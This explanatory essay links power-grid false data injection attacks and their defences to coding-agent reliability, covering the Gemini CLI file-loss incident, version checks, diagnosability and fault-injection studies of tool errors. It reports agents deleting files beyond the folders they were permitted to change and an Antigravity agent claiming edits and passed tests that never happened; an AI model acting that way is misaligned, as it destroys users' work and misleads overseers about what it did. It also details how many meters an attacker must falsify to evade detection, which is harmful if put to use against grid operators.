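Each removal reduces redundancy, though. If only one meter provides information about some part of the state, the estimate always fits that meter's reading exactly, so the residual is zero even if the reading is wrong. Engineers call such a meter *critical*. The procedure in *Data Framing Attack on State Estimation* (2013) assigns critical meters a normalised residual of zero, so it never removes them.

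Like the tank's bank of observers, the test can point to the wrong meter when two errors agree. If the true value is 10 and the meters read 13, 13 and 10, the residuals are +1, +1 and −2, and the program throws out the only accurate meter. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) reviews several methods that grid engineers developed for such "interacting" errors, and notes that all of them start by checking whether the overall residual is too large.

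If all three meters read 13, it isn't. The estimate is 13, every residual is zero, and the estimate is wrong by 3.

### Why some errors leave no trace

Liu, Ning and Reiter proved that the same thing can happen in any grid that fits the linear model. Let a be a list of errors added to the readings, and suppose that a = Hc for some list of numbers c. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH)c = x̂ + c

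and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r

The estimate shifts by exactly c, but the residual r does not change. Lowering the threshold or using a different statistic won't reveal the error if the test still uses only r. In the three-meter case, c = 3 and Hc = (3, 3, 3).

The proof works because Hc is exactly how the readings would change if the state really changed by c. The false readings are therefore what accurate meters would report if the grid were in a different state. In a longer version under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) also prove the converse, that only errors of the form Hc leave the residual unchanged. Other errors can still go undetected if they keep the residual under the threshold.

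The errors do not have to be equal. Take three buses, A, B and C, joined in a triangle by identical lines. Because flows follow differences in angle, the flow from A to B plus the flow from B to C must equal the flow from A to C. A fourth meter measures the net output of B, which is the power leaving B along the lines minus the power arriving. All values are in megawatts:

| Meter | True value | One bad reading | Coordinated errors |
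|---|---|---|---|
| Flow from A to B | 100 | 250 | 250 |
| Flow from B to C | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| Flow from A to C | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Net output of B | 100 | 100 | −200 |

With one bad reading, the residuals are 100, 0, −50 and 50, and the largest normalised residual belongs to the faulty meter, between A and B. With the coordinated errors, all four residuals are zero. The control centre would conclude that B is drawing 200 MW when it is supplying 100 MW, and that the line from B to C carries a quarter of its real load. An operator who relied on this estimate could send more power down the line and overload it.

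### How many meters it takes

Liu, Ning and Reiter considered an attacker who knows H and can falsify some of the readings. They proved that control of any m − n + 1 meters is always enough to introduce an error the check cannot detect. The IEEE 300-bus system, a standard test network, has 1,122 meters and 299 unknown angles, so the guarantee requires control of 824 meters.

An attacker who can choose which meters to falsify needs far fewer. Changing the angle at one bus affects only the meters near it, as in the triangle, where the meter between A and C needed no change. In simulations, four meters were enough at the weakest point of the test systems, and ten were enough in most cases to put a chosen error into a chosen angle of the 300-bus system. When the attacker controlled a random 30% of the meters, an attack was possible in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus system and about 10% on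 a 118-bus system. The number of readings that depend on the attacked angle matters more than the average number of readings per unknown, which is almost four in the 300-bus system.

These simulations used the linear model, but control centres generally run a nonlinear one. Teixeira and colleagues therefore tried such attacks on actual control-centre software, with a model network of 27 buses, and very large errors still went undetected. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) cites an experiment on software of this kind in which the estimate was off by more than 50% of the nominal value without triggering an alarm.

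Such an attack would still be hard to carry out on a real grid. According to the 2011 paper, the attacker needs to know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and outages, and needs access to meters that are often in guarded substations. Experienced operators might also notice something odd. But undetectable errors can also occur without an attacker. Wu and Liu showed in 1989, according to the same paper, that some errors in the control centre's map of the network are undetectable too. These errors make H wrong even when the meters are working correctly.

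### Protecting enough meters

It follows that the operator can rule out undetectable errors by protecting enough meters from falsification that their readings alone determine the whole state. Let H_P be the rows of H for the protected meters. An undetectable error Hc must leave their readings unchanged, so H_P c = 0. If those readings determine the state, the only solution is c = 0, and no undetectable error exists. If they don't, some nonzero c also solves the equation, and Hc is an undetectable error that affects only unprotected meters.

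Bobba and colleagues (2010) showed in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* that, to detect such attacks, it is necessary and sufficient to protect a set of *basic measurements*, meaning n readings that determine the n unknowns. They also considered verifying selected parts of the state independently. In the triangle, the flows from A to B and from A to C together determine both unknown angles, so protecting those two meters is enough. The protected meters don't have to be more accurate than the others, as long as whatever corrupts the others cannot affect them. Bi and Zhang mention guards, video monitoring and tamper-proof communications as ways to protect meters.

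Protecting one meter per unknown is expensive, because a large grid can have several hundred unknowns. Bi and Zhang proved a version of the condition for partial protection: a chosen group of angles is safe exactly when the protected meters determine them. If the operator protects only the meter between A and C, the angle at C is safe but the one at B is not. A poorly chosen meter can leave both angles unprotected. If the operator protects only the meter for B's output, an attacker can change the three flows to 150, 250 and 400 MW, which leaves B's output at 100 and makes both angles wrong. Finding the cheapest sufficient set is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every large network, but Bi and Zhang's approximate method handles a 300-bus case in seconds and comes close to the best solution.

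### Changing the grid, and forgeries that fit too well

Later researchers looked for ways to detect these errors without protecting so many meters. One way is to change the grid itself. Some lines have devices that adjust their reactance, which sets how much power flows for a given difference in angle. Adjusting the reactance changes H, so an error built from the old H may not fit the new one. *Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids* (2021) gives 20% to 50% as the typical limit on the adjustment.

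Suppose the operator of the triangle raises the reactance of the line from B to C by 25%. That line's flow is now weighted by 1.25 in the sum around the triangle, so the old falsification of +150 and −150 MW leaves a mismatch of 37.5 MW. The mismatch is only a quarter of the error, so a smaller attack might still be lost in the noise. According to *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (2024), a "complete" version of this defence rules out every undetectable attack based on outdated knowledge of the grid, although much of this work relies on the DC model. The method can't reveal a shared offset of 3 in three meters on one quantity, because all three readings move together however much the operator changes that quantity.

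Xiao and Weng showed that the underlying limit also applies to the nonlinear model, and that an attacker doesn't need to know the lines' exact properties. For each of six test grids with 14 to 200 buses, they trained a neural network on simulated past readings, with the general form of the power-flow equations built in, and used it to alter readings. The altered readings passed the chi-squared test at least as often as genuine readings should at the test's false-alarm setting, and a detector trained on data let through even more. Their formal guarantee assumes that the neural network reproduces noisy readings exactly, which a trained network can only approximate, so the simulations are the stronger evidence.

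Some forged readings, however, fit better than genuine ones. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, tested three attacks in which a neural network replaces the whole set of readings with invented ones. The neural network learns the predictable part of past readings and averages away much of the meter noise. In a 14-bus system, J had a median of 40.2 for genuine readings and between 1.9 and 10.0 for the forgeries. The usual test flags readings only when J is above 56.9, and it caught at most 5% of the forgeries. With a second threshold, for values of J that are too low, the test caught 89% to 99% of them across two power networks, with false alarms on about 4% of genuine readings.

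This improvement is easy to make but narrow. Detection fell to about 70% in a trial where the meters' noise was correlated, and the experiments did not include attackers who adapt to the new test, for example by adding realistic noise. The test also misses the original attack, because adding Hc to real readings preserves their noise and leaves J unchanged.

### Agreement without independence

Xiao and Weng describe the residual geometrically, as the distance from the actual readings to the nearest set of readings that the physics allows. A false set of readings can have a residual of zero, so consistent measurements are evidence of truth only if there is reason to think their errors are independent.

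Suppose each of the three meters has a 1% chance of reading 3 too high on a given day. If the meters fail independently, all three do so on one day in a million. If they send their readings through a single converter that has a 1% chance of adding 3, all three read 3 too high on one day in a hundred. In both cases, the control centre sees three readings that agree.

Extra meters don't solve this. Give each meter its own noise with variance σ² and let all of them share an error with variance τ². The average of m meters then has an error variance of

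σ²/m + τ²

The first term shrinks as the number of meters grows, but the second does not. With σ = 0.5 and τ = 3, the average of a hundred meters is typically wrong by about 3. The residuals depend only on the meters' own noise, so an engineer who assumed independence would calculate a typical error of 0.05. In a real grid, many readings pass through the same substation equipment and communication links, so counting meters overstates the number of independent sources.

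For a language-model agent, this predicts that comparing sources will not reveal an error they all inherited. Suppose a project's instructions, a configuration file and the agent's own notes all describe a server as a test copy, and all trace back to one outdated document. They will agree, just as the three meters at 13 did, and a fourth copy would make the belief look better supported without making it more likely to be true. Comparison should still catch an isolated error, such as a note the agent copied wrongly. The lower threshold for J has no obvious counterpart here, because accurate sources would also give identical answers to such a question. The shared origin may even be the agent's own interpretation, if the agent is so convinced of something that it explains away all contrary evidence. The equivalent of a protected meter would be an environment check that bypasses the shared origin,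 such as a query to the server itself.

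## Gemini CLI in July 2025: a coding agent and a folder that did not exist

In July 2025, Google's Gemini CLI lost a user's files after skipping an environment check that would have taken one command. Gemini CLI is a coding agent that works in a terminal, where it can run the same commands as its user. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying it out on a Windows computer, asked it to rename its working folder and move the files in it to "anuraag_xyz project". The agent tried to create a folder with that name, moved the files, and then could find neither the folder nor the files.

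AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to 21 July and points to Gupta's public bug report, number 4586, with what it calls a purported transcript. Gupta published a longer account on 25 July, which WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) summarises. A discussion on the forum Hacker News, copied on the site frontpage, quotes some of the commands and the agent's closing message. Together they give this sequence:

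| Step and command | What the agent believed | What was true | What output it saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rename the working folder | It could not rename a folder it was inside | The same | Apparently an error, which it read correctly |
| 2. `mkdir`, to create the new folder | The folder now existed | By Gupta's account, it did not | Nothing it took for an error |
| 3. `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` | The files were in the new folder | They had left the working folder, but no new folder held them | Something it took for success |
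| 4. Move the remaining subfolders | They could follow the files | The destination was still missing | A listing in which the subfolders were still there |
| 5. Find the files and move them back | The files were in the new folder | There was no such folder to restore them from | No new folder, and an empty working folder |

WinBuzzer calls the destination a sub-directory, but the two dots in the command mean the parent folder. The new folder should therefore have appeared next to the working folder, so checking whether it existed would have meant looking there.

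Step 4 left subfolders behind. A commenter who had read the output pointed out that `move *` moves files but not folders, and that the agent seemed not to expect this. Although the leftover subfolders had a harmless explanation, they didn't match the agent's prediction, which was a reason to check the destination before moving anything else.

### Where the files went

According to Gupta, Windows renames a file when it is moved to a folder that doesn't exist, so each file in turn took the name "anuraag_xyz project" and overwrote the one before, until only the last was left. WinBuzzer repeats this as fact, and the AI Incident Database presents it as reported. But Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had prepared the analysis with the help of AI. All three accounts rely on that analysis, so their agreement doesn't confirm it.

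The documentation of the commands doesn't fit the explanation well. In Command Prompt, the older Windows shell, moving a single file to a missing path renames it, according to cmd.konomi.app's *Move to a Different Directory*. Moving several files to a missing path with a wildcard such as `*` causes an error instead. Microsoft also says that `move` asks before overwriting a file unless it runs from a batch script. For PowerShell, the newer shell, Microsoft's *Move-Item* describes a case in which the first file takes the missing folder's name and the command then reports an error because a file of that name already exists. In that case, one file would be renamed and the rest would be left unchanged.

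If the files had been overwritten, one file called "anuraag_xyz project" should also have survived, but a commenter in the frontpage thread found none in the output. Others suggested that the agent's sandbox, which restricts the folders it can access, had interfered with the commands. Nobody in the thread settled the question. Even the failure of `mkdir` is inferred from the missing folder, and the agent wrote only that the command "likely failed silently".

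Files do overwrite one another in this way, though. In *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reports losing 883 files after an agent wrote a renaming script for the bash shell and ran it in another shell, zsh. Bash puts the matched part of a file's name into a variable that zsh leaves empty by default, which would explain why all the files got the same new name.

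### Cheap checks, and when each would have worked

Each command an agent runs implies a prediction. After `mkdir`, a listing of the parent folder should show a new name. After `move`, the destination should contain as many files as left the source. Comparing such a prediction with what is there gives a residual with only two values, match or mismatch, and needs no threshold. Four checks of this kind were available to Gemini CLI:

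| Check | When it would have raised the alarm | Files moved by then | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the exit code of `mkdir` | After step 2 | None | The command succeeds at something else |
| List the parent folder | After step 2 | None | The agent lists a different folder |
| Refuse to move files unless the destination is an existing folder | At the start of step 3 | None | The folder exists but is the wrong one |
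| Count the files at the destination | After step 3 | All | The move can't be undone |

An exit code is a number that a command returns when it finishes. By convention, zero means success. Gupta's analysis suggests that the many possible error codes may have confused the agent, but as a commenter replied, a program only has to check whether the code is zero.

However, the exit code helps only if the model receives it. *Critical "Execution Hallucination" in Gemini API Shell-Tool Integration*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, includes a sample tool that passes a command's output and error text to the model but not its exit code. With such a tool, a command that fails without printing anything looks the same as a successful `mkdir`, which also prints nothing in Command Prompt.

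An exit code of zero also means only that the command did what its text specified. If the agent had left out the quotation marks around the new folder's name, `mkdir` would have returned zero after creating two folders, "anuraag_xyz" in the parent folder and "project" in the working folder, because Command Prompt treats a space as the end of a name. In the Cursor case, each renaming could have returned zero while it destroyed the previous file. Counting the files after the second renaming would have shown one new file instead of two.

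Listing the folder catches these cases because it shows the actual result, whatever the command reported. Engineers call this a read-back or a read-after-write check, and its absence is the main fault identified in Gupta's analysis. Gemini CLI may not have been able to make the check in the ordinary way, since according to its closing message, security constraints kept it from searching outside the project folder. If so, it sent the files to a place it couldn't inspect, and a rule against writing where the agent cannot read would have stopped it at step 2, when it tried to create the folder there.

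The read-back has to come from a program that reads the disk. In *Antigravity bug*, a user of Google's Antigravity coding tool describes an agent that reported finished edits and a list of passed tests. The user then checked the disk six times, looking at the files' existence, contents and modification times and at the project's history for new commits. The user found none of the claimed changes, nor the test script whose results the agent had reported.

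Unlike the other checks, refusing an unverified move can be built into the command, so it works even when nothing prompts the model to check the destination. On Windows, adding a backslash to the end of the destination is enough, because Windows then treats the path as a folder. A commenter who tried this with a missing folder got an error and the line "0 file(s) moved". The Linux version of the command has a `-t` option that never treats the destination as a new file name. JP Software sells a Windows shell whose `move` command can check that the destination is a folder and offer to create it if it's missing.

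### Version checks

A read-back confirms the agent's own change, but it doesn't show whether a person or another program changed the file after the agent first read it. Suppose an agent reads a settings file at 10:00, the user corrects a line at 10:05, and the agent writes back its edited copy of the 10:00 version at 10:10. This overwrites the user's correction, but a read-back still finds exactly what the agent meant to write.

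A *version check* prevents this. When the agent reads the file, a program stores a tag for that version. Just before the agent writes, the program computes the file's current tag. If the two tags differ, the program refuses the write and the agent has to read the file again.

The tag can be the time of the last change, which is quick to look up. But saving a file without changing anything also updates the time, which causes a false alarm, and some programs restore the old time after a change, which hides the change. A *hash* is more reliable. It is a short value calculated from the whole contents, and with a good hash function, the chance that two different files share a hash is negligible, even if they differ by only one letter. However, the program must read the entire file each time to calculate it.

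Web servers use the same idea, which the HTTP standard calls a conditional request. The server sends a page with a tag, such as "v7", in a header called ETag. A client that wants to replace the page sends the tag back in a header called If-Match. If the page's tag is still "v7", the server accepts the change. If someone else has changed the page and its tag is now "v8", the server rejects the change with error 412, "Precondition Failed". An asterisk in place of the tag means "only if something exists at this address", which is close to the condition that Gupta's files needed.

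Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies a version check to files. According to its documentation, its editing tool won't change a file unless the agent has read it in the current conversation and the file hasn't changed on disk since. The check covers only edits made with that tool. An agent can still move, overwrite or delete a file without passing the check if it uses shell commands, as Gemini CLI did.

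### What version checks miss

Many facts have no version tag. For example, no tag changes when a server stops being a test copy and starts serving customers. For the phone number, Ren and Zhang had to build a substitute by storing queries with their answers, which works only for facts that a query can retrieve.

Something can also change between the check and the write. If the agent runs one command to compare and another to write, the model may spend several seconds producing text between them. A tool that does both shortens the gap to a fraction of a second. Only a system that compares and writes in one indivisible step, as a well-built web server does, eliminates the gap.

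A check can pass because the agent runs it on the wrong object. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that in September 2026 Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds. The developer had told it to change only a test copy, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026). Cross attributes the error to a Windows *junction*, a folder entry that leads to another folder, so that a path beginning in the test copy can end in the live project. The cause is hard to confirm because the story comes from the developer's own Reddit post, which has since been deleted.

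If the junction was the cause, both a directory listing and a hash check would have passed. The files were where the agent expected them, and a file reached through a junction has the right hash because it *is* the live file. The agent needed to resolve each path to its real location and compare that with the folder it had permission to change. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports a case in which the agent mistook the user's home folder for a temporary backup. The folder existed and was up to date, but the agent had misidentified it.

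### When a fault has to come to light

For the water tank, there was a test for whether any sequence of readings could reveal a fault. A folder either exists or doesn't, so there are no equations to solve. *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Sengupta, Lafortune and colleagues, 1995) gives an equivalent test for systems that move between separate states.

They describe a system by the sequences of events it can produce. An observer sees some events, such as a command and its output, but not others, such as a valve sticking or a folder failing to appear. Let P be the operation that deletes the unseen events from a sequence, leaving what the observer sees. A fault f is *diagnosable* if there is a number n such that, for every sequence s that ends in f and every continuation t of at least n events,

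if P(w) = P(st), then w contains f

where w is any sequence the system can produce and st is s followed by t. In words, within n events of the fault, every history that fits the observations includes the fault. The same n has to work for all continuations, so a single one that hides the fault for good is enough to make it undiagnosable.

Suppose `mkdir` prints nothing whether or not it works, and moves look the same in both cases. Then two of the possible sequences are

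create, *fail*, move, move, move, …
create, *succeed*, move, move, move, …

The two histories differ only in the events in italics, which P deletes. They look identical no matter how long the agent keeps moving files, so the fault is not diagnosable.

Giving the agent permission to list the folder doesn't change this, because in one possible continuation it never does. Gemini CLI was in roughly that position. If the program around the model forces a listing after every `mkdir`, the sequences become

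create, *fail*, listing without the folder
create, *succeed*, listing with the folder

and the fault is diagnosable with n = 1. Passing on a reliable exit code has the same effect. A rule that forces a listing at least once in every ten events also makes the fault diagnosable, with n = 10, but by then nine moves may have gone wrong.

To track such a system, Sampath and colleagues build a *diagnoser*, a program that lists every state consistent with the observations so far and marks whether a fault would have led there. A fault is undiagnosable exactly when the diagnoser can remain forever unable to tell a faulty run from a healthy one. After a silent `mkdir`, the list has two entries: the folder exists and nothing has failed, or the folder is missing and `mkdir` failed. Gemini CLI acted as if only the first were possible. An agent that kept both would have had a reason to check that the folder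 existed before moving anything.

Diagnosability depends on what the system reveals, but an agent can still ignore that evidence. If the wildcard move produced the error that the Command Prompt documentation describes, Gemini CLI received the error at step 3 and misread it. Language models overlook wrong or surprising tool results, so a program that stops the agent on an error is safer than one that only shows the agent the message. The definition of diagnosability also relies on a complete model of possible events. Engineers can write one for a valve, but a shell has thousands of commands and options, and a model that leaves out junctions will treat a deletion in the live project as one in the test copy.

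When files can be lost, the alarm has to come before the damage is permanent, so a bound on the delay isn't enough. Paoli and Lafortune (2005) added this condition in *Safe Diagnosability for Fault-Tolerant Supervision of Discrete-Event Systems*, which requires detection before the system carries out any of a list of forbidden actions. For Gupta's folder, detection would have to come before the agent moved the first file.

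A backup allows more time to catch a mistaken deletion. In November 2026, during a job that only involved renumbering pages, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Cross reports that Baude recovered the files from Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach. In *agent deletes user's .git*, kingarrrt reports that Gemini CLI deleted the folder that holds a project's history, and that a file-system snapshot saved it. The Cursor user found no snapshot of the 883 files. Someone on the forum suggested looking for old versions in any cloud service that had synced the folder, within a 30-day window.

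## Tools that return wrong values: a fault-injection experiment

An agent observes its environment through tools, much as a control system does through gauges and meters. If a tool returns a wrong value, the agent can form a false belief without making a mistake. Gemini CLI probably lost files because a command failed without a clear error message, but one incident can't show how often agents miss such failures. To measure that, researchers break tools on purpose and record what the agents do, a method called *fault injection*.

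A *loud fault* comes with an error message, such as one reporting a service timeout. A *quiet fault* comes with no error message and returns a well-formed but wrong value, such as an account balance of $560 when the true balance is $800.

Quiet faults also occur without anyone injecting them. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, tested 15 scientific databases through the tools that agents use to reach them and confirmed 91 quiet failures. The most common problem was missing data. In one of their examples, an interface returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent presents them as "the records". Each test targeted a suspected failure, so the results don't show how common quiet faults are in ordinary use.

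### One fault per trial

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) used 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests tool use in simulated environments that run as working programs. The environments include a file system, a trading account, travel booking and the controls of a car. In each trial, software between the agent and its tools made at most one call go wrong.

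Three of the four faults caused obvious failures: a timeout, an unavailable tool, and a call rejected as if someone had renamed one of its parameters. The fourth changed a returned value without any error and kept its type and shape. It changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. The environment stayed correct and later calls worked normally, so an agent that called the tool again would have received the true value.

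The six models formed three pairs: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3. Each pair had a *reasoning* model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, and an *instruct* model from the same family, which doesn't. None was among the strongest models of late 2026.

Kraishan ran every combination of model, task and condition twice, for 1,440 trials, and repeated the design for the two Claude models with an extra line in the prompt, for another 480. The fault never occurred in 226 of the 1,920 trials, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool, so Kraishan analysed the remaining 1,694.

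### Deciding whether an agent noticed

Another language model judged whether the agent had treated a tool's result as a problem. This judge received one tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, none of which indicated whether Kraishan had injected a fault. In trials without a fault, the judge assessed a call from the middle of the trial, which gave a false-alarm rate.

Kraishan checked the judge by labelling 100 trials by hand. On the 92 trials with both labels, the two agreed 85.9% of the time. Some agreement would occur by luck, and the usual correction is a statistic called kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kraishan reports a kappa of 0.69, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 55% of trials:

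κ = (0.859 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.69

That is good enough to compare conditions, but individual labels are often wrong. An earlier version had a third label for agents that noticed an anomaly and explained it away. Its kappa was only 0.47, so Kraishan merged the labels, and the study doesn't measure how often agents did this.

The judge could assess only stated beliefs. An agent that registered a problem but wrote nothing about it counted as having missed it.

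### What the agents noticed, and what it changed

| Condition | Problem noticed | Same end state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Wrong value, no error | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Agents noticed 91.3% of loud faults and 58.8% of quiet ones. The three loud faults call for different responses, but agents noticed them at almost identical rates. Timing doesn't explain the gap between loud and quiet faults, because timeouts and wrong values both typically occurred at the second step. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message rather than to the content of the result.

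The third column is Kraishan's measure of recovery. It needs a baseline because, even without a fault, two runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Compared with that baseline, only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery.

The wrong values look harmless in this column, which measures only the state of the environment. If an agent reads a false balance and reports it to the user, the user is misinformed, but the column shows no harm because the account is unchanged.

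*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) has the same limitation. Gupta ran 1,280 episodes with two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and scored them by their end state. In a comparison of single fault types, agents succeeded in 98.75% of episodes with timeouts, 97.5% with incomplete responses and 93.75% with rate limits (refusals after too many requests). Each rate is based on 80 episodes, so the three amount to one, two and five failures, too few to show that rate limits, a loud fault, do the most harm. An incomplete response also does no harm if the part the agent needs is still there. Gupta didn't measure whether agents noticed the faults, and the count of faults that agents encountered leaves out altered responses.

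Quiet faults do much more damage when the task depends on the wrong value. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 167 e-commerce cases in which a correct answer requires the true value. The models completed 72% to 83% of the tasks with correct values, but only 28% to 40% with quiet faults. The models noticed 21% to 34% of quiet faults and 47% to 59% of loud ones. These rates are lower than Kraishan's partly because Zhang and colleagues counted a problem as noticed only if the agent also acted on it. Still, they give no sign that newer models have overcome this weakness.

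Agents also often fail to recover from quiet faults that they notice. In the RITE runs where a model noticed such a fault, it completed 66% of the tasks if it called the faulty tool again and 39% if it didn't. In Kraishan's experiment, agents recovered about 56% of the time whether or not they had noticed the fault, but that comparison mixes different types of fault. Within the same type, agents that noticed the fault recovered more often, though the link weakened once Kraishan also accounted for differences between models.

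### More reasoning, fewer reported problems

In Kraishan's 450 matched pairs of fault trials, reasoning models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their instruct siblings but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Recovery didn't differ reliably between the two.

| Reasoning minus instruct, in points | Noticed | Changed next action | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | −6.2 | +4.3 | −1.9 |
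| DeepSeek | −4.0 | +8.7 | −3.2 |
| Qwen | −16.6 | +17.8 | −2.5 |

Kraishan suggests that deliberation helps a model find another course of action more than it helps the model check a returned value. Another explanation is also consistent with the measures. A reasoning model may notice an anomaly while deliberating and act on it without mentioning it in its reply, in which case it would score low on noticing and high on changed actions.

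The measure of changed actions is also hard to interpret for quiet faults, because an agent that believes a wrong value and moves on to the next step has changed its action too.

Three pairs are too few to support a general claim about reasoning models. Qwen accounts for much of the difference, and the Claude result depends on the statistical method. DeepSeek R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran.

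### How well agents tell wrong values from right ones

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since an agent that complained about everything would notice every fault. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one number. Suppose that each result gives the agent some level of suspicion, that these levels follow a bell curve, and that faults shift the curve upwards without changing its width. The agent reports a problem whenever its suspicion passes a fixed threshold. The *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the size of the shift in standard deviations:

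d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. For Kraishan's results,

loud faults: d′ = z(0.913) − z(0.268) = 1.36 + 0.62 ≈ 2.0

quiet faults: d′ = z(0.588) − z(0.268) = 0.22 + 0.62 ≈ 0.8

A d′ of zero would mean the agent was equally likely to complain whether or not there was a fault. The d′ for quiet faults is a rough estimate, because the 95% interval is 46% to 71% for their detection rate and 18% to 37% for the false-alarm rate.

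The water tank's leak of half a centimetre per step eventually shifted each innovation by one standard deviation. A quiet tool fault is therefore slightly harder to detect from one result than the leak was from one reading. A CUSUM could also add up the leak's effect over many readings, but a tool may return a wrong value only once.

Raising the agent's threshold for flagging results wouldn't solve this. If the agent flagged only 1% of correct results, the same two curves imply that it would catch only about 7% of quiet faults.

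### Why most of the alarms would be wrong

In the experiment, quiet faults were about as common as fault-free trials. In ordinary use they are presumably much rarer, which changes what an alarm is worth. Suppose that 1 tool result in 100 is corrupted and that an agent handles 10,000 results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 59 | 41 | 100 |
| Correct | 2,653 | 7,247 | 9,900 |
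| Total | 2,712 | 7,288 | 10,000 |

Only 59 of the 2,712 alarms are right, so an alarm raises the probability that a result is corrupted from 1% to just 2.2%. The absence of an alarm lowers it to 0.6%. For half the alarms to be right at the same detection rate, the agent would have to flag only about 0.6% of correct results, instead of 26.8%.

The true share of justified alarms may be higher. Kraishan's environments also produce real errors, such as failed logins, and agents acknowledged 90% of them. The 26.8% excludes trials in which the assessed call returned such an error. But a successful call can still expose a real problem, such as a search with no matches, so some of the remaining alarms were probably justified. The share also depends on how common corruption is. If 1 in 10 results were corrupted, about 20% of alarms would be justified.

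Whether 2% is too low depends on what happens after an alarm. If the agent calls the tool again, it makes about 46 extra calls for each corrupted value it flags, which may be acceptable when calls take little time or money. But a person asked to review 2,712 alarms would probably soon stop reading them.

### Why a warning helped in one study and not in another

In 480 additional trials, Kraishan added a line to the prompt telling the agent to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what it expected. The rate at which agents noticed faults rose by 0.6 points for the instruct model and 2.5 points for the reasoning model, but neither change was distinguishable from chance. For quiet faults, the rate fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

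An earlier study, *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), gave models arithmetic problems along with answers from a faulty calculator. Each answer had a changed digit, a flipped sign or a value that was much too large or too small. One version of the prompt warned that the tool could be wrong and asked the model to verify the tool's output. When models reasoned step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which scored 86% and 93% without the warning, gained two or three percentage points.

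Kraishan notes that these models had to judge a single output on request, while the agents in the newer experiment had to spot an anomaly in the middle of a task. This difference may be part of the reason. But Sun and colleagues also had models judge whether an object detector or an action planner had made a mistake in a simulated household. This was also a single judgement on request, and the warning barely helped. With step-by-step reasoning, no score changed by more than two points out of 100.

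Unlike in the household test and Kraishan's tasks, the model can work out the answer itself in arithmetic. A warning prompts it to do so, and it can then compare its answer with the tool's. But a model can't work out the balance of someone's trading account by reasoning, so a warning there gives it a reason to doubt the value but nothing to compare it with.

Warnings can also lower a model's threshold for rejecting any output, correct or not, without improving d′. When Sun and colleagues asked models only to accept or reject the calculator's output, warnings and similar cues led the smaller models to reject many correct answers.

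Kraishan's standard instructions already told agents to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly. The extra line therefore added less than the warning in the calculator study, and it competed with that instruction.

A more detailed prompt did help in ToolMaze, a benchmark that Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduced in *When Tools Fail*. They ran each of its 400 tasks without a fault and with four kinds of fault: loud or quiet, and temporary or permanent. The prompt told agents to check that fields were present and values reasonable, and to stop and report if no tool could complete a step. Under temporary quiet faults, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate from 7% to 43% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 6% to 28%, while MiniMax-M2.7's stayed at about 9%. Even with this prompt, agents' recovery rate was 37 percentage points lower for quiet faults than for loud ones.

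ToolMaze's quiet faults are much easier to recognise than a balance that is 30% too low. Zhu and colleagues required them to be detectable by common sense, such as a stock of −5 items, or the weather in Tokyo when the agent had asked about Beijing. A reminder to look for such faults may be enough for a model to catch them.

Zhang and colleagues also added a separate step in which the model considers whether to trust each result before using it. All three models given this step noticed more quiet faults and called the tools again more often. But they completed only slightly more tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed no more than before.

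### Checks outside the model

A program between the tool and the agent can test each value before the agent sees it. Checking only the format would miss nearly all of Kraishan's quiet faults, because the values kept their type and shape. Engineers use three stronger tests for sensors.

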